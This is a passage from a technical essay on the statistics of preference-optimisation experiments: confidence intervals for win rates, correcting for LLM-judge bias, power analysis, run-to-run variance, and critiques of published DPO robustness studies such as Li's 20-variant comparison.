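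Related prompts also contain less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error. A preference test that takes several prompts from each conversation also needs a standard error that accounts for grouping.

### Win rate against accuracy on held-out pairs

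Several robustness papers report accuracy on held-out pairs, either instead of a win rate or alongside it. A pair counts as correct if its margin $g$ is positive, so measuring accuracy requires no judge and no newly generated text.

A pair can have a positive margin even when the trained model is more likely to write the rejected response. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response is 20 lower than that of the rejected one under the reference model, and 15 lower after training. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5, so the pair counts as correct, but the trained model is over three million times more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one.

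The probabilities of both responses can also fall. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and of the rejected response by 30, the margin is 2. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either, and which pair accuracy does not measure.

An effect on win rate can be much larger or much smaller than the effect on pair accuracy. Flipped labels lowered the win rate of Luo and colleagues' DPO model far more than its accuracy. Under heavy contamination, FA-DPO's lead over DPO was much larger in accuracy than in win rate. A paper that reports only pair accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its method improves the answers people would read.

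Pair accuracy takes little compute to measure and can be very precise. With 10,000 pairs and an accuracy of 65 per cent, its standard error is about half a percentage point. It is useful for checking whether a method learned the intended ranking, if the held-out labels are trustworthy.

### The interval around a single win rate

If each prompt ends in a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $\hat p$ on $n$ independent prompts is

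$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 50 per cent win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or ±3.5 points. This interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling prompts and answers. Training the model again would add variation, and a biased judge can shift the whole interval.

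The win-or-loss formula gives too large a standard error if ties count as half a win, because scores that include halves vary less than scores of only 0 and 1. In the example with 200 ties, the formula gives 2.2 points, but the standard error calculated from the scores themselves is 1.7. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models had also used this formula for fractional scores.

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. The interval is unreliable for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 100-question tests with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time, and the problem is worst when the true success rate is near 0 or 1.

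A model that wins on all 30 prompts in a test shows how badly the method can fail, because its standard error is zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval avoids this by moving the centre towards 50 per cent and adding a term that remains even when every outcome is the same:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

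For 30 wins out of 30, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 89 to 100 per cent. For 27 out of 30, it runs from 74 to 97 per cent, while the usual normal approximation gives 79 to 101. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50 per cent, the two intervals are almost identical.

The bootstrap is a third way to get an interval. It draws $n$ prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the win rate. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95 per cent of the win rates form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the intervals were too narrow on small tests. The bootstrap is more useful for large tests with scores whose uncertainty has no simple formula. Each draw should take whole prompts, with all their answers and verdicts, or whole groups of related prompts.

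### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

When two methods answer the same prompts, some prompts are easy for both and some are hard for both. A paired comparison removes this shared variation. Suppose that methods A and B each face the same reference answers on 500 prompts:

| | B wins | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 230 | 80 | 310 |
| A loses | 60 | 130 | 190 |
| Total | 290 | 210 | 500 |

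A's win rate is 62.0 per cent and B's is 58.0, so A leads by 4.0 points. The 360 prompts on which both win or both lose don't affect the lead. If $b$ is the number of prompts on which only A wins and $c$ the number on which only B wins, the standard error of the lead is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{140 - 0.8}}{500} = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

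Treating the two win rates as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 points for their difference. An unpaired comparison would need about 72 per cent more prompts for each method to match the precision of the paired one. Even with pairing, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the data are consistent with no difference.

Most papers report only the two win rates, so readers can't calculate the paired standard error. In this example it could be as low as 0.9 points, if A wins wherever B does, or as high as 4.0, if the methods disagree as often as their totals allow. The lead of 4.0 points could therefore be strong evidence or almost none. Papers could easily let readers calculate the standard error by including the four counts or the verdict on each prompt.

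### Small test sets

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, looked for intervals that work with 15 to 100 test items and built the recommended ones into a Python package called evalstats. He tested each method on simulated scores and on small random samples from large benchmarks, using the full-benchmark score as the true value. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so for pass-or-fail scores.

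| Interval | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 100 items | Real, 15 items | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success rate, bootstrap | 69% | 91% | 86% | 95% |
| One success rate, Wilson | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Paired difference, bootstrap | 63% | 89% | 83% | 96% |
| Paired difference, Bonett–Price | 99% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

The Bonett–Price interval uses the paired formula after adding one imaginary prompt on which only A wins and one on which only B wins. In the 500-prompt example, this barely changes the result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired scores, but Arawjo found that Bonett–Price performed better in the worst cases and ran much faster. For a paired significance test, he recommends a version of McNemar's test, which compares 80 with 60 and ignores the other prompts. It gives a p-value of about 0.09 in this example.

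The simulated scores included success rates of 2 and 98 per cent, where the bootstrap performs especially poorly. It should perform better on win rates closer to 50 per cent. Arawjo left win rates to future work, although a win rate without ties has the same mathematical form as the pass rates he tested.

In one of his demonstrations, eight prompts for a small language model are scored on 20 test items drawn from a set of 120. Choosing the prompt with the highest score picks the wrong one 43 per cent of the time. With 20 items, evalstats could rule out the worst prompt on only 3 per cent of draws, compared with 97 per cent with 80 items. Eight prompts also make 28 pairs, so some differences will look significant by chance unless the intervals are widened. A robustness paper that compares several methods at several flip rates makes at least as many comparisons, so its intervals need to be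 widened too.

### What the judge's mistakes do to a win rate

The intervals so far describe how often the judge prefers a model, which may not match how often people do. If people prefer the model on 60 per cent of prompts and the judge agrees with them 80 per cent of the time, the measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 per cent. Randomly flipping 20 per cent of training labels has the same diluting effect. Every lead over 50 per cent shrinks to three-fifths of its true size, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many prompts.

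Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, allow the judge to make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge picks the model's answer when people prefer it, and $q_0$ the chance that it picks the opponent's answer when people prefer that one. If π is the true win rate, the judge reports on average

$$p = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

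The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's preferences. In the example, J is 0.6, and the correction turns 56 per cent back into 60 per cent but also divides the standard error by 0.6.

The judge's error rates have to come from comparisons that people have labelled too, and this adds uncertainty. With $m_1$ human verdicts for the model and $m_0$ against it, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate as

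$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

The next table applies this to 805 judged prompts and another 200 comparisons with human labels, 120 of which favour the model. It omits Lee and colleagues' minor adjustment for small samples.

| Estimate | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 56% | ±3.4 |
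| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 60% | ±5.7 |
| Corrected, error rates from 200 human labels | 60% | ±10.9 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±5.8 |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the true value. Correcting the estimate with the judge's estimated error rates gives a wider interval than using the human labels alone, because the correction uses those labels only to estimate the error rates and discards their information about the win rate. Lee and colleagues also find that a judge improves on human labels only for some combinations of judge accuracy and win rate.

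Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the human labels. It starts from the average human verdict on the labelled prompts and adjusts it by how much the judge's average differs between the two sets of prompts:

$$\hat\pi = \bar Y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,\big(\hat p_{\text{all other prompts}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled prompts}}\big)$$

The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts correlate more strongly with human ones. By a formula that Arawjo recommends for planning, these 200 human labels combined with the judge are as informative as about 278 human labels alone. That gain is modest, and this judge falls just short of Arawjo's rule of thumb, a squared correlation with human verdicts of at least 0.4. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time reaches about 0.35.

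Prediction-powered inference needs people to label a random sample of the same model's comparisons. The correction by Lee and colleagues still works if the labelled set has a different share of wins, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

### Length and style

A judge that prefers a certain style makes more mistakes in one direction than the other. A judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the values in one of Lee and colleagues' examples, is right 80 per cent of the time on evenly matched answers but reports a win rate of 60 per cent instead of 50. Language-model judges are known to favour long answers, confident answers and their own answers, so a training method can raise its win rate by changing style alone.

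If the judge has the same error rates for both methods and J is positive, its mistakes can shrink the lead but can't reverse it, because the difference in reported win rates is $p_A - p_B = J(\pi_A - \pi_B)$. If the error rates differ, the reported lead can have the wrong sign. Suppose method A writes long answers, for which the judge has the lopsided error rates above, while for method B the judge is right 80 per cent of the time in both directions.

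| Win rate against the reference | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to people | 55% | 60% | −5 |
| According to the judge | 63% | 56% | +7 |
| Corrected with B's error rates for both | 72% | 60% | +12 |
| Corrected with each method's own error rates | 55% | 60% | −5 |

More prompts would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it. The shared correction makes the false lead larger because it divides the bias by J, which is less than 1.

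In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and other models judged whether the answers were correct. One judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but 0.09 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident result with the wrong sign. These were judgements of correctness, but Fiedler notes that the same equation applies to win rates.

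Fiedler proposes reporting J for each model and the difference between them as a warning sign. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but he acknowledges that a small one doesn't make a shared correction safe. In the table, J is 0.6 for both methods, so the difference is zero and gives no warning. Comparing $q_1$ between the methods, and $q_0$ separately, would reveal the problem.

AlpacaEval 2 is designed to remove the effect of length without human labels. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the model's answer and the reference. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length difference set to zero. For instance, if a model wins 60 per cent of the time and the regression attributes all of its advantage to longer answers, its length-controlled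 win rate is about 50 per cent.

*RainbowPO* reports that this adjustment, introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes on their answers. The correlation covers a leaderboard of models that differ widely in quality, so it is much weaker evidence about a gap of a few points between two versions of the same model.

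The adjustment is also incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the target length in a model's instructions, and the model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to be useful or too long to read. A regression can't separate a judge's preference for length from the value of a more complete answer, so it may also remove part of a real improvement. The adjustment doesn't account for other features of style, such as lists or a confident tone.

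A judge can be biased towards one method even if it agrees well with people, which is the evidence researchers often use to defend it. In Arawjo's simulations of two-way verdicts, a judge with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) produced false positives about 37 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

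Arawjo also tested this on real essays by students learning English. Six language models scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed well with those of trained raters (weighted κ = 0.66). The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). He then corrected the models' scores using 30 human-rated essays per topic, and repeated this with 300 random samples. The corrected test found a difference between topics in only 5 per cent of the samples.

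To compare two DPO methods, people would need to label both methods' answers to the same randomly chosen prompts. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per method, and whoever writes the judge's instructions shouldn't use those labels to improve them. Thirty labels are enough for the correction to work as intended, but leave wide intervals. The correction also treats the human verdicts as the truth, so if the raters themselves favour long answers, the corrected win rate will be biased towards them too.

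## How many prompts and training runs does a robustness claim need?

Even with an unbiased judge, a small test can miss a real difference between two methods. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. The usual target is 80 per cent power with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time when there is no difference. Reaching that target takes enough training runs as well as enough test prompts, because training the same method twice gives two different models.

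### How many prompts a lead needs

Power depends on the size of the true lead δ compared with its standard error:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|}{\mathrm{SE}} - 1.96\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Power reaches 80 per cent when the lead is 2.8 standard errors, because Φ(0.84) is 0.80. If the score on each prompt has variance $V$, the number of prompts needed is

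$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

In a head-to-head comparison without ties, $V$ is $p(1-p)$ and δ is the distance of the win rate $p$ from 50 per cent. The last column of the table gives the power of a test with 805 prompts, the number in AlpacaEval.

| True head-to-head win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Power with 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 9% |
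| 52% | 4,900 | 21% |
| 53% | 2,200 | 40% |
| 55% | 780 | 81% |
| 60% | 190 | over 99% |

Halving a model's lead over a 50 per cent win rate quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. AlpacaEval has enough prompts to reliably detect a 55 per cent win rate, but not a 52 per cent one.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 805 prompts, a win rate has to reach about 53.5 per cent to be significant. If the true win rate is 52 per cent, every significant result in the right direction overstates the lead over 50 per cent by at least 70 per cent. When journals and readers focus mainly on significant results, small studies will exaggerate leads even if everyone reports honestly.

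### Hölder-DPO's lead on OASST1

The largest models Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on were Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B. They trained both on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, and had a small GPT-4.1 model judge the answers.

| Method | Ministral-8B win rate | NeMo-12B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 57.37% | 59.92% |
| DPO | 58.01% | 60.21% |
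| Dr. DPO | 60.58% | 61.96% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.14% | 64.73% |

On Ministral-8B, Hölder-DPO leads Dr. DPO by 2.56 points. If the two methods answered separate sets of prompts, $V$ would be the sum of the two variances, 0.233 + 0.239 = 0.472. Reliably detecting a lead of this size would then take

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.472}{0.0256^2} \approx 5{,}600 \text{ prompts per method}$$

If the two models answered the same prompts, $V$ is the share of prompts on which only one of them wins, minus δ². If that share is 30 per cent, which is a guess, the number of prompts needed falls to about 3,600. Under the same assumption, detecting the 5.13-point lead over DPO takes about 890 prompts.

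Fujisawa and colleagues name the dataset and the judge in their appendix but don't give the number of test prompts. We can try to infer it from the win rates, because only certain fractions round to a given four-digit figure. The four results for Ministral-8B match 179, 181, 189 and 197 wins out of 312, and no smaller number of prompts gives all four. The chance that four unrelated figures would all fit some number of prompts up to 312 is less than 1 in 10,000. However, the NeMo-12B results don't fit 312 or any other number up to 1,000. Fujisawa and colleagues may have calculated them on other prompts or averaged several evaluations, so 312 is only an inference.

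If it is right, Hölder-DPO's 2.56-point lead over Dr. DPO amounts to eight prompts. If the two methods' results differ on 30 per cent of prompts, the 95 per cent interval for the lead runs from −3.5 to 8.6 points, and a test of this size had about a 13 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 2.56 points. The paper's Golden HH experiment had 2,310 test examples, and with that many prompts the same lead would be significant in a paired test (p ≈ 0.02).

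The four methods rank in the same order on both models, which is some evidence that the difference is real, since this would happen by chance only once in 24 times. The two results may not be independent, though, if both models trained on the same flipped labels and answered the same prompts. Each figure in the table is a single value without an error bar, so the table doesn't show how much the win rates would change if the models were trained again.

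### What more prompts cannot fix

Suppose a researcher trains two methods $R$ times each, using $F$ different random draws of flipped labels, and tests them on $n$ prompts. The variance of the lead is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{lead}) \approx \frac{V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{judge}}}{n} + \frac{2V_{\text{seed}}}{R} + \frac{2V_{\text{flip}}}{F}$$

$V_{\text{prompt}}$ covers the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers, and $V_{\text{judge}}$ covers random variation in the judge's verdicts. Both shrink as the number of prompts $n$ grows. $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between runs that differ only in the random seed, which controls, for example, the order of the training pairs. $V_{\text{flip}}$ is the variance due to which labels happened to be flipped. $V_{\text{seed}}$ and $V_{\text{flip}}$ do not depend on $n$.

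Which labels get flipped matters because a language model has a limited number of labels on each topic. With a flip rate of 40 per cent and only 25 pairs on a topic, about 15 per cent of random draws leave most of that topic's labels wrong. Models trained in two studies with the same flip rate can therefore learn different things. Training both methods on the same flipped labels removes the part of this variation that affects them equally from the comparison. Repeating the training with new seeds but the same flips doesn't reduce the rest.

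The next table assumes that each method has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, with new label flips in every run, and that the methods disagree on 30 per cent of prompts.

| Prompts | Runs per method | Standard error of the lead | Lead detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3.7 points | 10.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 500 | 5 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
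| 5,000 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

With one run per method, even an infinite number of prompts couldn't bring the smallest detectable lead below 7.9 points. These figures also depend on knowing the run variance, which a researcher can't estimate from one run per method.

Variance between runs can be far larger than this. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied online DPO, in which the model writes new response pairs during training and a judge labels them. They trained Gemma-2B to be less harmful, then measured its accuracy on seven general benchmarks. When they chose the pairs at random, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 points with another, with standard deviations between seeds of 15.9 and 14.1 points. When they chose pairs by the model's uncertainty, the average changes were less than half a point, with standard deviations below 1.

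Oh and colleagues attribute the large spread to individual seeds on which the model collapsed. An average and a standard deviation describe such results poorly, since most runs are fine and a few are disastrous. If one run in five collapses, three runs have a 51 per cent chance of including no collapse, which would make the method look stable. A robustness paper should therefore show the result of every run.

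### Why decoding seeds are not training runs

A random seed can also control how a finished model samples its answers. Generating answers from one trained checkpoint with ten decoding seeds and averaging the win rates gives a more precise estimate for that checkpoint, but doesn't show how another checkpoint trained by the same method would perform. If this checkpoint happens to be 2 points better than the method's average, all ten win rates will include those 2 points, and the error bar will be small because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

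Papers don't always make the distinction clear. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with DPO in a chart of averages over "five random seeds", which could mean either kind. A clear report would state how many models the researchers trained and whether each run drew new label flips.

Several training runs don't make up for a small test set either. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) replaces DPO's better-or-worse labels with graded scores, and reports its main results as averages over three runs with different seeds. Each of its mathematics test sets has 150 problems, and repeating the training doesn't add any. If two models get different results on 30 per cent of the problems, a test of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 12.5 points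 or more. On the three sets drawn from the same sources as the training problems, the method improved an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by 5.6 to 6.6 points. Similar gains on six other models make chance a less likely explanation, though all seven models were tested on the same problems.

### The robustness advantage

A lead over DPO on contaminated labels doesn't show that a method is robust, because the method might have the same lead on clean labels. The robustness advantage subtracts that clean lead:

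$$A = (M_\varepsilon - D_\varepsilon) - (M_0 - D_0)$$

$M$ and $D$ are the scores of the new method and DPO, and the subscripts give the flip rate. For example, GAPO's accuracy was 2.8 points higher than DPO's with 40 per cent random flips and 3.5 points higher on clean labels, so its robustness advantage was −0.7 points.

This contrast is harder to estimate than a simple lead because it combines four scores instead of two. If the scores' errors are independent and of similar size, its variance is twice that of a lead, so the same precision takes twice as many runs of each kind of model. There are also four kinds of model to train instead of two, so the total number of training runs quadruples. The number of prompts also doubles. Distinguishing a head-to-head win rate of 55 per cent from 50 takes about 780 prompts, but distinguishing a 55 per cent win rate on contaminated labels from a measured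 50 per cent on clean ones takes about 1,570 in each comparison.

Using the same prompts for all four models helps if the new method tends to win on the same prompts whether or not the labels were flipped. The clean and contaminated models also have to face the same opponent, because otherwise the contrast would mix the effect of the flips with the effect of the opponent.

Testing the contaminated lead and the clean lead separately can't show robustness, even if only the contaminated one is significant, because the difference between them may not be significant. Suppose the contaminated lead is 4 points and the clean lead is 3, each with a standard error of 1.8. The contaminated lead is significant (p = 0.03) and the clean lead isn't (p = 0.10), but the robustness advantage is 1 point with a standard error of 2.5, so there is no evidence that flips made any difference.

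### Many methods and many flip rates

A paper that compares five methods with DPO at four flip rates makes 20 comparisons. If none of the methods differed from DPO and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, so each comparison must reach p < 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 per cent, but each comparison then needs about 1.9 times as many prompts and runs for the same power.

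Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni and gives the same protection against false positives. For 20 comparisons, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Researchers can also avoid much of the power loss from correction by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the average robustness advantage at flip rates of 30 and 40 per cent, and treating the rest as exploratory.

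Neither correction removes the error that comes from a shared baseline. If DPO's runs turn out badly by chance, every method in the paper will look better than it is. Training the baseline more times than each of the other methods reduces this error. When $k$ methods are compared with one baseline, the most efficient number of baseline runs is about $\sqrt{k}$ times the number for each method, so with five methods DPO should get a little over twice as many.

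Picking the best setting is a hidden form of multiple comparison. If five settings of a method are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points above the true average. Researchers who choose a setting by its score on the test prompts, and then report that score, count this luck as part of the method's performance.

### Twenty DPO variants on clean labels

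Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran an unusually large comparison of DPO variants in OXRL, a software framework that keeps everything except the loss function the same. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct on pairs drawn from its own answers to GSM8K's training problems, with no flips added. Ordinary DPO and 19 variants had five training runs each, 100 in all, with each variant at its published default settings. The score was the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems the model answered correctly, not a win rate.

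Li compared each variant with DPO using Welch's t-test, which allows the variance across runs to differ between the two methods, and applied a Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold of p < 0.0026. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
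| Distributionally robust DPO | 50.89% | 2.13 | +1.12 | 0.44 |
| cDPO | 50.72% | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| DPO with a hinge loss | 49.87% | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains of about 1 point, and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

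The study was too small to support that conclusion. With five runs per method, its power to detect a Cohen's d of 0.8 is only about 20 per cent before correction and about 2 per cent after it. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation between runs. Li states that five seeds give 80 per cent power to detect differences of at least 1 point, or a Cohen's d of at least 0.8, but reaching that power at d = 0.8 would take 26 runs of each method without correction and about 49 with it.

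The study also couldn't test both halves of the claim equally well. DPO's standard deviation is 2.27 points, so a 1-point difference is an effect size (d) of 0.44, which would take about 155 runs of each method to detect after correction. With five runs, the study could reliably detect only a d of about 3.4, or nearly 8 points. SimPO's deficit was larger than that, but no variant gained nearly as much.

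ORPO's lead of 4.12 points therefore missed significance but was not negligible. The 95 per cent interval for the lead, taken alone, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Allowing for 19 comparisons widens it to about −2 to 10, so the data are consistent with no lead and also with a very large one. ORPO, which uses no reference model, adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning by itself scored 54.4 per cent in the same study, which is a plausible reason for a real lead.

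These t-tests treat the five accuracies per method as the data, so they account for variation between runs but not for the choice of test problems. A lead on these 1,319 problems might be smaller on other problems, and it might disappear on a larger model. SimPO was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters but the best of the five methods tested at 7 billion, with 85.8 per cent against DPO's 83.9.

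### When different seeds give the same run

Li also found a bug that had removed the seed variation from many of the runs. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training data, uses a seed of 0 unless it is given another one. OXRL didn't pass one, so every run used the same pairs in the same order, and the rest of the training was deterministic. Three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18 per cent.

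After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each.

| Method | Score before the fix | Scores after the fix | Average after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66% | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36% |
| IPO | 52.39% | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24% |
| KTO | 51.71% | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15% |
| DPO | 51.18% | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08% |
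| SimPO | 43.44% | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67% |

The methods kept the same order, but all three new scores for DPO and for SimPO were lower than the originals, by an average of 2.1 points for DPO and 4.8 for SimPO. The original results had shown no apparent variation between seeds, which is a sign of a fault when the training runs are supposed to be independent.

The standard deviations that Li reports for these reruns are also somewhat too low, because the calculation divides by the number of runs instead of the number of runs minus one. For DPO, the usual formula gives 0.75 points instead of 0.61. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty from having only three runs, since the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate.

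The bug also raises a problem for the comparison of 20 variants. Li reports that 12 of them each ended with the same loss on all five seeds, which suggests that the five runs produced the same model. Since the models answered without random sampling, each of those variants should also have had the same accuracy on every seed. But every variant in the results has a standard deviation of at least 0.60 points, and Li doesn't explain the source of this variation. If it comes from the evaluation and not from training, the p-values for those 12 variants don't measure run variance.

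The result for ORPO depends on which DPO runs serve as the baseline. ORPO's original five runs lead the three DPO reruns by 4.8 points, and Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.001, which would pass the corrected threshold. This isn't a fair test, since Li didn't retrain ORPO after the fix and nobody planned the comparison in advance, but it means that "none of the variants beat DPO" is a fragile finding. The study also measures only the clean lead, $M_0 - D_0$, so it can't show how any variant handles wrong labels.

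### Showing that two methods are equally good

Failing to find a difference between two methods is not evidence that there is none, especially when the test's power is 2 per cent. An equivalence test can provide evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tests whether the true difference lies within it. The methods count as equivalent at the 5 per cent level if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for their difference lies between minus and plus the margin.

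In Li's study, the hinge-loss variant came closest to DPO, scoring only 0.11 points higher. But the 90 per cent interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 2.9 points, so the data don't show that the two are equivalent within 1 point, or even within 2. If two methods were identical and had DPO's run variance, showing equivalence within 1 point with 80 per cent power would take about 90 runs of each. Showing it within 2 points would take about 23 runs of each.

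Many robustness claims are claims of equivalence. A paper might claim that a method "keeps its performance" at a flip rate of 40 per cent because its score was not significantly lower than on clean labels. A study with few prompts and one training run could reach that result for almost any method. The claim needs a stated margin, such as a loss of no more than 2 points, and a confidence interval that excludes any larger loss. The test can be one-sided because only a loss matters.

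### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new method has a robustness advantage of 5 points in win rate over DPO when 40 per cent of labels are flipped. The design consists of ten replicates. In each one, the researcher

1. draws a new random set of flipped labels and a new training seed;
2. trains four models, DPO and the new method on the clean labels and both again on the flipped ones;
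3. has all four answer the same 500 prompts, which no other replicate uses;
4. has a judge compare each answer with a fixed reference answer, in both orders;
5. calculates the robustness advantage from the four win rates.

The result is ten independent estimates, and a t-test can show whether their mean differs from zero. Their spread includes the variation from prompts, judge, seeds and label flips, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate each source separately.

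If the methods disagree on 30 per cent of prompts, the prompts contribute a variance of 0.6/500 to each estimate, or 12 in squared percentage points. If each model's win rate has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the four models contribute 4 × 1.5² = 9. Each estimate then has a variance of 21, and the average of ten estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{21/10}$ = 1.4 points. Under these assumptions, the power to detect an advantage of 5 points is about 86 per cent.

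A more conventional study would train each of the four models once and test them all on 5,000 prompts. It would need the same 20,000 comparisons with reference answers, but the training variance would stay at 9 and the standard error would be 3.2 points. The researcher couldn't measure the training variance, so the reported standard error would cover only the variance from prompts and would be 1.1 points. Even if there were no true robustness advantage, the study would find a significant one, in either direction, about half the time.

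The extra work is in training, which takes 40 runs instead of 4. By Li's figures, a DPO run on one H100 processor takes about 20 minutes for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about six hours for the 7-billion one. Forty runs would take about 13 hours for the smaller model and 240 hours for the larger. At Li's price of roughly $3 an hour, the larger model's runs would cost about $720. Li's runs are short, however. Fujisawa and colleagues report 24 hours per run, so the same design would occupy one processor for 40 days.

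The assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points is the weakest part of the plan. Li's reruns had standard deviations between 0.3 and 2.2 points by the usual formula, but these were for accuracy on clean labels, and heavy contamination could well increase them. At 3 points, the design would need about 17 replicates for 80 per cent power. A pilot with a few runs on flipped labels would help, if the researcher then plans for a standard deviation well above the pilot's estimate. The researcher can also use the pilot to check that different seeds produce different data orders and losses.

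Testing three new methods instead of one would take about 12 replicates with a Bonferroni correction. Each replicate would need eight models, for a total of about 96 training runs. DPO and the new methods should all get the same amount of tuning before the first replicate, on prompts that the final test doesn't use.

The plan should also state what a null result would mean. If the average advantage over ten replicates were zero, with a standard error of 1.4 points, the 90 per cent interval would run from about −2.7 to 2.7. The researcher could then rule out an advantage of 3 points or more, but not one of 2.

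## Do the published robustness gains hold up?

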